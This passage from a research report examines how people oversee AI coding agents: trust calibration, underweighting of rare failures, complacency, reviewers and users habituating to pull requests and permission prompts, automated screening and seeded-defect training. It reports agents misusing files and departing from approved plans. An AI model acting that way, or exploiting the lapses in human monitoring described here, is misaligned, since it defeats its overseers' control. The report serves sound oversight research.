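| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when it was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. So they had learned to tell good answers from bad, rather than just becoming more suspicious of everything.

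Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate that it is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

In this model, *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. When the AI claims 50% confidence, the second term is zero, so only *b* matters. At the start, people's *b* was about 0.6, so they took 50% confidence to mean roughly a 65% chance of being right. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had an average *b* of −1.9, so they took the same claim to mean a 13% chance.

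The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These people mostly stopped using the AI's confidence, while the successful learners came to treat high confidence as a warning.

This looks more encouraging than the slow learning on the grammar, travel and picture tasks, but participants had 50 rounds instead of ten and only had to learn what one number meant. The researchers had also made that number unusually informative, so that someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A phrase such as "should work" is less precise than a number, and the programmer doesn't find out within seconds whether it was justified. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

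Someone who gets advice from an AI has to judge both the case at hand and the AI's general reliability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people judge the case at hand in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They showed 377 participants pictures of faces and asked how likely the person pictured was to be over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. Participants who were already nearly certain barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. They changed their estimates most when they were nearly certain and the AI disagreed, and less when they had been unsure. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was. A programmer who is sure a function is wrong may likewise become less sure when the assistant insists it is right, though the programmer can often settle the disagreement by running a test, which isn't possible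 with a photograph.

### Why rare failures get too little weight

An assistant that fails on 2% of tasks will often look perfect. About 67% of users will see no failures in their first 20 tasks (0.98<sup>20</sup>), and 36% will see none in their first 50. The other third of users will see at least one failure in their first 20 tasks, which suggests a failure rate of 5% or more. Users who judge by their own count after 20 tasks will therefore all get the rate wrong, with most underestimating it and the rest overestimating it.

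Psychologists distinguish between decisions from description, in which people are told the odds, and decisions from experience, in which they learn the odds from results. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons. One always paid 3, and the other paid 4 on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest. Across the trials, 63% of choices went to the riskier button. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier described the same odds to people in words, only 20% chose the riskier option. People who learned the odds by pressing buttons acted as if they gave too little weight to the rare zero payoff.

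The difference might have come from making repeated choices rather than from experience itself. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues separated the two in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They gave 100 students three problems each from a set of six. Half the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons to sample results as often as they liked, then made a single choice for real money.

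One of the problems closely resembles deciding whether to check code. People could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average (3 points against 3.2). It was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned by sampling. Checking code also means accepting a small, certain loss to prevent a rare, large one, so experience seems to make people less willing to check.

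Part of the reason is that people took small samples, with a median of 15 presses per problem across both buttons. Small samples are more likely to underrepresent a rare result than to overrepresent it. In this experiment, 78% of people saw the rare result less often than the odds predicted. In another problem, one button gave 32 points on 10% of presses, and 18 of the 25 people who sampled it never saw the 32. Hertwig and colleagues also explored whether people gave too much weight to the most recent results.

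Researchers disagree about how much of people's underweighting of rare events is explained by small samples. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people may simply not have seen the rare events often enough, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight such events even apart from this. Showing programmers a fuller record of the assistant's results should fix the problem if they just haven't seen enough failures, but it may not be enough if they also neglect failures they have seen.

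An experiment on checking supports the second view. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2022) had 48 people, mostly students, decide 100 times whether to check a product before accepting it. Skipping the check earned 2 points on 90% of trials and lost 11 on the rest. Checking earned 1 point on 90% of trials and lost 1 on the rest. Checking was slightly better on average (0.8 points against 0.7), although skipping gave the better result nine times out of ten. Participants weren't told the odds, but they saw the results of both choices after each trial, so they learned of every loss whether or not they had checked.

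On the first trial, 71% of people checked, compared with 54% on the second and 23% on the third. The average over all 100 trials was 41%. Someone who completed all 100 would have seen about ten of the large losses, so a lack of evidence can't explain why people kept checking too little. However, they lost only about a tenth of a point each time they made this mistake.

Roth and colleagues suggest that people decide by recalling a few past trials. In their model, a person draws between one and nine earlier trials at random and picks whichever choice did better in that sample. Checking does better if the sample includes a large loss, but a sample of five contains no such loss about 59% of the time. The model predicted that people would check on 34% of trials, fairly close to the observed 41%. Even a person who remembers every past trial could therefore behave as if rare losses hardly ever happened.

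Programmers would face the same problem with checks that are worth making. If 5% of changes contain a fault and a check catches 60% of faults, each check has a 3% chance of finding one. After 20 checks, there is a 54% chance that none has found a fault. A programmer who judges by her recent experience may decide that checking payment code is a waste of time, even though each check saves far more time on average than it takes.

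Something similar happens with safety devices outside the laboratory. Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron reported in 2006 that in the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which makes it less attractive to thieves. Within about two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching it. They bought the device because they knew about the risk of theft, but whether they used it seemed to depend on their experience of parking, when usually nothing was stolen. Buyers may also not have realised in the shop what a nuisance removing the panel would be, so the example doesn't prove that underweighting the risk was the cause. Everyone on a software team could likewise agree to a rule requiring tests for every AI-written change, and few might still follow it a month later.

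### Steady and varying reliability

These studies are about how often people choose to check. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) looked at whether people notice when an automated system fails. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves.

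For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine had missed, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. When watching the systems was the only task, people caught failures very well, and varying the reliability made no difference.

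The study compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor, so the result doesn't by itself show that success makes people careless. It suggests that people monitor automation less well once its behaviour has settled into a pattern, at least when they have other things to do. Someone who writes code while an agent works in another window is in a similar position, but a diff takes much longer to read than gauges in a simulator.

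Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it invites blame. In a flight-simulation experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as being unable to detect an automation malfunction. Under that definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who argued in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. Moray argued that operators can miss signals even when they monitor enough.

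An operator with several instruments to watch may do best to check one particular gauge once a minute. If a fault shows on that gauge for only ten seconds, she will miss five out of six such faults even though she is checking as often as she should. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would need to know how often she looked and how often she ought to have looked. The researcher can't work out either from the number of faults she caught.

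The objection applies to code. A programmer who skips a check on a throwaway script and misses a fault may still have made a good decision. If she skips the same check on payment code after three good results, she is checking too little, even if the code turns out to be sound.

Moray's argument can also explain part of the difference between constant and varying automation. People whose routine was steadily good had less reason to watch it, so even an ideal learner would have looked less often. Inattention is harder to defend in people whose routine was steadily poor, because they had good reason to keep watching.

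Despite these doubts, this experiment and the work on rare events both suggest that visible, irregular mistakes can keep people checking, while steady success gives them reasons to stop. Suppose one assistant fails on 20% of functions and another on 2%, and a programmer sees every failure. The chance that she has seen at least one in the last ten functions is 89% with the first assistant and 18% with the second. If she goes by what she remembers from recent work, she will probably keep checking the first and stop checking the second.

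That is no reason to prefer the worse assistant. If she checks all of its functions and finds 60% of the faults, 8 bad functions in every 100 still get through, compared with 2 from the better assistant if she never checks it. She would have to catch 90% of the worse assistant's faults to do equally well.

If her check is weak, however, she may not be able to tell which of the two she has. A very inconsistent assistant can still look steady to her, and then its inconsistency won't keep her alert.

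A stronger check would reveal more failures, and it might also make her more willing to keep checking. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues found that making checks useful more often got people to check much more than lowering the cost of checking did. For a programmer who has begun to skip checks, a test that regularly finds something may help more than a quicker test that seldom does.

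## Staying attentive when most changes are sound

The programmer's ten-minute check of her payment code is well worth doing, but about 97 times in 100 she spends those ten minutes and finds no fault.

### Why checking fades

Someone who approves changes faster and faster may have stopped paying attention to them, may be tired, may have come to expect no faults, or may have good reason to trust the assistant. These causes look much the same to an observer, but they call for different responses.

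Habituation means responding less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless permission prompts may approve the next one before reading it. Habituation is usually specific to the signal, so a prompt that looks different can restore her attention for a while. Fatigue comes from sustained effort and affects most demanding work. A tired programmer reads an unfamiliar prompt as badly as a familiar one until she rests.

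People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may be hasty keypresses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that when targets were rare, people often pressed "nothing there" too quickly and knew at once that they were wrong. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A programmer who approves a command may not have that chance, because the command runs immediately. Reading code is also slower and more deliberate than searching an image, so the effect may be much larger or smaller when someone reviews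 a diff.

The last possibility is a reasoned decision to check less. Even an ideal reviewer should be harder to alarm when faults are rare. Suppose every change gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Sound changes average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects anything above a threshold *t*. If *q* is the share of changes with a fault, *L* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of rejecting a sound change, the best threshold is

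*t* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *q*)*F* / (*qL*)].

If the two mistakes are equally bad and half of the changes are faulty, the best threshold *t* is 1, and she misses 16% of the faults. If only 5% are faulty, *t* rises to 2.47 and she misses 68%, even though she can tell faulty changes from sound ones as well as before. If a missed fault is 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best threshold at 5% is 1 again. A reviewer who starts to require stronger signs of a fault when faults are rare is therefore probably making a mistake with payment code, but may not be with throwaway scripts.

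| Explanation | What has changed | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to one kind of signal | A signal that looks different or matters more often |
| Fatigue | The capacity for any demanding work | Rest, or less to check |
| Low prevalence | How soon she stops looking and how easily she becomes suspicious | Meeting faults more often |
| Reasoned decision | Her estimate of what a check is worth | Evidence of missed faults, or higher stakes |

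### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for fading attention among people who review pull requests from coding agents such as Copilot and Devin. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such pull requests. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025 and came from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and divided them into tenths.

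| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the change or formally asking for another version. The approval rate dipped several times as it rose. When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

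Between January and June 2025, approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for human-written ones, so a general increase in leniency cannot alone explain the rise. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects, and 728 reviewers appeared in both sets. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human-written changes.

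Approvals may have risen because reviewers stopped looking or because the code got better, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of how the quality of the agents' code changed. A reviewer who always approves 60% of sound changes and no faulty ones, and comments on the rest, could stay just as attentive and still approve more. Her approvals would rise from 27.9% to 42.4% of all changes if the share of sound changes rose from about 47% to 71%. It is hard to say whether the agents improved that much in seven months.

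Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments declined by 22% as approvals rose. But better code would also reduce comments, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). That correlation is partly expected, because an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes.

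Other checks are also inconclusive. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier reviews probably don't explain the rise, though changes of the same size can differ in quality. In a separate model for each reviewer, experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience and date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so their effects are hard to separate. Among the agents, only Copilot showed a clear increase (9.1 points, 95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were compatible with no change.

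The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably queueing, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the code.

Review comments are hard to interpret in other studies too. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Reviewers may have been paying closer attention, or the code may have had more faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the others. Familiarity with AI-written code can't easily explain the decline on the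 others, unless many of them also contained AI-written code that left no trace. Longer changes and busier reviewers could also have reduced comments.

### More changes for each reviewer

Clearer evidence of how workload affects review comes from a mid-sized software company's internal records, which He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025.

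The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more changes, which looks more like a limit on capacity than habituation. AI-labelled changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

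Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, declining slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Flat revert rates are weak evidence of vigilance, though. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. If the bill-splitting function loses a cent, nobody may notice for months, and then a developer will probably correct one line instead of reverting the change. The share of changes reverted can also stay flat while the number of reverts grows. At this company, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold by one estimate, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

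The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human reviews may have found little. Either would make reducing human review a reasonable choice. But the company's revert rate alone doesn't show that the choice was reasonable.

### Permission prompts

A coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times in a session, so users have far more opportunity to become habituated than they do in code review. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about these prompts and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the permission questions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. People may not notice or admit this, so the true share could be higher.

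The interviews suggest that attention fades in several ways at once. One person found the requests repetitive and "stopped caring", which sounds like habituation. Another read every request and called it exhausting. A third described skipping review when a delivery was due in three hours. Yet people also said they adjusted their checking to the risk, as they would if they were making a reasoned decision. In the survey, 76.6% checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected.

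Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. The company published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97 in 100 requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve those 97. The same users reject some of the agent's plans, but this isn't necessarily a sign of vigilance. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design or has thought of something to add.

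Measuring vigilance requires knowing which requests people should have refused. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At some point in each session, the text of an ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

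Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation or fatigue could explain the decline, and the test can't separate them. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. Fading attention explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers missed the command even early on.

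The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because they were not working on their own code and had no files of their own to lose. They may also have assumed that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. Their catch rate may therefore be lower than that of programmers at work, but such a low rate still makes it hard to believe that most people read every prompt.

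### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions, but they may be supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

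Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The finding counts against the simple explanation that people stop paying attention as they gain experience, because we would then expect them to interrupt less.

Users may interrupt more partly because they have lost another way to intervene. Suppose a new user refuses an unwanted action at the approval prompt in 4% of turns and interrupts in another 5%. If she then switches off the prompts, she will have to interrupt in 9% of turns to stop the same actions, even though she is no more attentive than before.

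Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. These figures don't show how many turns needed stopping, so we can't judge from them whether users interrupt too rarely.

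The comparison is also between people at different stages, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Some may have changed the settings just because they disliked the default, which required approval for each action.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may have been reasonable, but it could still have gone too far, because an average success rate doesn't show which failures they missed.

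### Fewer and more informative prompts

If too many prompts wear people out, one response is to prompt them less often. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background. They all supervised the same 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested.

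One group approved or refused every action. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. A third group had a language model review the actions. The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. That was roughly 20 percentage points lower than for people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), and about 14.5 points lower than for the automated review.

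Most people did not use the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. Writing the rules also took enough time to cancel much of the benefit, so total supervision time was not reliably lower.

The people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The low-prevalence effect may partly explain the difference, since seven in 18 actions were unwanted in this study, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. But the studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and what counted as a bad action.

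Making prompts more informative might help more than showing fewer of them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of weaknesses that would let them do so. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the cases and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, so even an alert user can't judge the request without opening the file. These reports can't show how often such problems occur, because people seldom report sessions that go well.

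Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary state until the user has seen their actual effects and accepted them. The agent can then work without asking permission for each command, and the user makes one informed decision at the end. In tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks, leaving the other 3 for the user to catch. The final list of changes can be long, which makes it as hard to review as any long diff. Some actions also need approval beforehand because they can't be undone, such as reading a password or sending it elsewhere.

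Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. They also warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as proof that a user wants future approvals to be automatic, because the user may have approved out of fatigue. These suggestions are sensible and based on interviews and a survey, but the researchers did not test whether they help people catch more problems.

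### Automated screening

In Anthropic's test, the company's automated check did much better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success rate did not decline as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point.

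That is a strong argument against asking people to approve every command, though not against human review in general. The test used obviously dangerous commands. A person may do better with a command that is dangerous only in her own project, such as one that deletes the only copy of a file, because she has information the automated check lacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

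Screening also sometimes blocks legitimate work, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Anthropic did not report how often that happened in this test. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user then has to make decisions she is out of practice at.

Screening also makes the remaining dangerous commands rarer. If one command in 100 is dangerous and the check stops 89% of those, about one in 900 of the commands that get through is dangerous. The low-prevalence effect suggests that a person watching these commands will miss a larger share of the bad ones than she would without screening. She will probably still be safer overall, as long as she and her employer don't count her watching as a full second layer of protection.

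Automated code review carries a similar risk. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it covered more pull requests than human review, and reverts did not rise as a share of all pull requests. But automated review may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, particularly if both misinterpret what the code is for.

### Reviewing plans

A plan gives the user fewer decisions, and they are about things she knows, such as what the app should do. Changing course also takes little work at that point, since the agent hasn't written any code yet. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way rather than everything at the end.

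The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but neither that figure nor a stated preference measures how many faults they catch. A plan can also be too general to contain the fault. "Add a function that splits the bill evenly" sounds right, and the user may approve it without thinking about the leftover cent. If the plan says how the function will round each share, she has a better chance of noticing. But a more detailed plan takes longer to read and is closer to the code she hoped not to review. She also still has to check the result, because an agent can depart from its plan.

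### Rotation and choosing what to review

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on later defects. Their study did not test these measures. If experience with an agent makes reviewers less attentive, a newcomer should be stricter. But the newcomer may also reject sound changes through unfamiliarity, and will know less about the project than the previous reviewer.

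Rotating reviewers doesn't reduce the total work, and a new reviewer encounters faults just as rarely as the old one. In Anthropic's test, even people early in a session refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so fresh testers in place of tired ones would still have missed most of them.

When reviewers don't have time to read every change, a team may do better to choose which ones a person should read. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can merge without human review, setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keeping track of the code that people no longer look at. Suppose a reviewer has time to read ten of the 60 changes she receives each month, and ten of the 60 affect payments. If she picks at random, she will read fewer than two of the payment changes on average, but she can read all ten if she starts with them.

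However, she learns nothing about the other 50, including whether the team was right to consider them low-risk. She could use one or two of her ten reviews on changes picked at random from those 50, which would give her at least some evidence about what gets through unreviewed. With so few, though, months could pass before she found a fault.

A reviewer might stay more alert if she met faults more often. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback after every answer, helped people keep catching targets once they became rare again. A team can't control when an assistant makes real mistakes, but it could create similar bursts with seeded defects, which are mistakes deliberately placed in code.

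## Training and testing people who oversee AI-generated code

Teams can also use seeded defects to test how well someone reviews code. Whoever plants the defects knows which changes are faulty, so the team can compare the reviewer's verdicts with the correct answers, which it can seldom do in everyday work.

### Measuring how well someone reviews

An acceptance rate is easy to collect but shows little about the quality of supervision. Suppose a reviewer judges 40 changes, 10 of which contain a seeded defect, and accepts 28, or 70%. She could have reached that rate by reading carefully and rejecting 9 faulty changes and 3 sound ones, or by rejecting 12 at random, which on average means 3 faulty changes and 9 sound ones.

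A reviewer's catch rate is the share of faulty changes she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she rejects. These rates are 90% and 10% when she reads carefully, and both are 30% when she guesses. A team needs both numbers because a reviewer can catch every fault by rejecting every change.

The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines them. For a reviewer who rejects any change that seems suspicious enough, d′ is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and sound changes make, in standard deviations. A team can estimate it from the two rates:

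d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. *z*(0.6) is 0.25, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. A reviewer who rejects 6 of the 10 faulty changes and 6 of the 30 sound ones therefore has a d′ of 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes rejected (of 10) | Sound changes rejected (of 30) | Acceptance rate | d′ |
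|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 6 | 70% | 1.1 |
| More suspicious | 8 | 12 | 50% | 1.1 |
| Better at telling faulty from sound | 8 | 6 | 65% | 1.7 |
| Guessing | 3 | 9 | 70% | 0 |

If the reviewer caught 6 faults and rejected 6 sound changes before training, and catches 8 and rejects 12 afterwards, she has only become more suspicious. That can still be worthwhile. On payment code, for example, catching two more faults could save 80 hours of work, far more than she would waste by rejecting six more sound changes. But her manager could have got the same result by asking her to be stricter. If she catches 8 faults and still rejects only 6 sound changes, she has become better at recognising faults, which is what training should achieve.

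A single test of 40 changes is too short to show that reliably. The 95% confidence interval around a d′ of 1.1 runs from about 0.2 to 2.0, so a rise to 1.7 could easily be luck. To detect a rise of that size, a team would need roughly six times as many changes both before and after training, which it could get, for example, by averaging the results of six reviewers.

The scoring should count a defect as caught only if the reviewer points to the fault. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a fifth of all changes because she dislikes their style will get credit for about two of the ten defects without noticing them. Someone must also check the 30 supposedly sound changes thoroughly. If 5% of them contain an unnoticed fault, that is one or two changes, and a reviewer who finds such a fault will have her correct finding counted as a false alarm.

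### Training people with failures

One way to prepare supervisors is to let them see a system fail before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and used the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. During an hour of training, it worked perfectly for one group but missed two of ten faults for the other. Every 20 minutes, an experimenter told the students in the second group how well they had done at finding faults.

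In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The latter group had also looked at the instruments more often while nothing seemed wrong. When the aid later missed another fault, the difference almost disappeared (22% against 18%), probably because both groups had by then experienced a miss.

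The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, at about the same rate in both groups. A fifth of these students had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong, so failing to look wasn't the only reason for the error.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn about the kind of failure they have met. A programmer who has practised on rounding errors may therefore check arithmetic carefully and still believe an agent's report that it has deployed a fix.

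These groups were small, and because the test came in the same session as the training, the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. The measures also did not include false alarms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on automation, concludes, however, that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Automation bias includes following wrong advice and missing problems that the aid does not report. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis fit that conclusion, but the result for the first missed fault suggests that training can at least make some of these errors less common.

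People can also learn from their own errors. In error management training, trainees explore a task with little guidance, and the trainer tells them that errors are a useful part of learning. Other methods lead people through each step so that they make as few errors as possible. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese of 24 studies with 2,183 participants, found an average advantage of *d* = 0.44 for error management training. This is Cohen's *d*, which compares groups of people and is different from d′. It means the average person with this training did better than about 67% of the people without it.

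The advantage was larger on tasks after the training (*d* = 0.56) than during it. It was largest on tasks structured differently from those in the training (*d* = 0.80), where the average trained person did better than about 79% of the others.

*Self-regulatory processes in error management training* examined why error management training works, in an experiment with 55 students learning a computer program. Students who received this training did better on transfer tasks than those whose training avoided errors (*d* = 0.75). The difference was explained by their better control of their emotions and by their thinking more about how they were working. The researchers judged this thinking from what the students said aloud. An extra module meant to encourage it did not improve performance further.

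The benefit on unfamiliar tasks would be useful to people who supervise an assistant, because its next mistake may be unlike the last. But trainees in such programmes mostly deal with their own errors and can often see that something has gone wrong, whereas a reviewer has to find someone else's error in code that appears to work. The evidence therefore applies more directly to debugging than to reviewing. This is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers without AI did better on debugging questions.

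### Planted targets and early answers

Threat image projection software tests airport security screeners during their ordinary work by occasionally adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Within seconds, the screener gets a message confirming that the item she flagged was a test or identifying what she missed. She encounters more targets than she otherwise would, and her employer gets an estimate of her catch rate.

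A software team could similarly seed defects into some of an agent's pull requests and tell the reviewer about them after she gives her verdict. This is riskier than using a fictitious gun, which disappears when the test ends, because a planted fault stays in the code until someone removes it. The merging software would have to block every seeded change automatically.

Reviewers also need to agree in advance that some of the changes they review will be tests. In 2021, Linux kernel maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there tested, without the maintainers' consent, whether deliberately flawed changes would pass review.

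Tests during ordinary work measure catches better than false alarms, because when a reviewer rejects a change with no planted fault, the team may not know whether she was wrong. The team therefore still needs a separate set of carefully checked changes to estimate d′.

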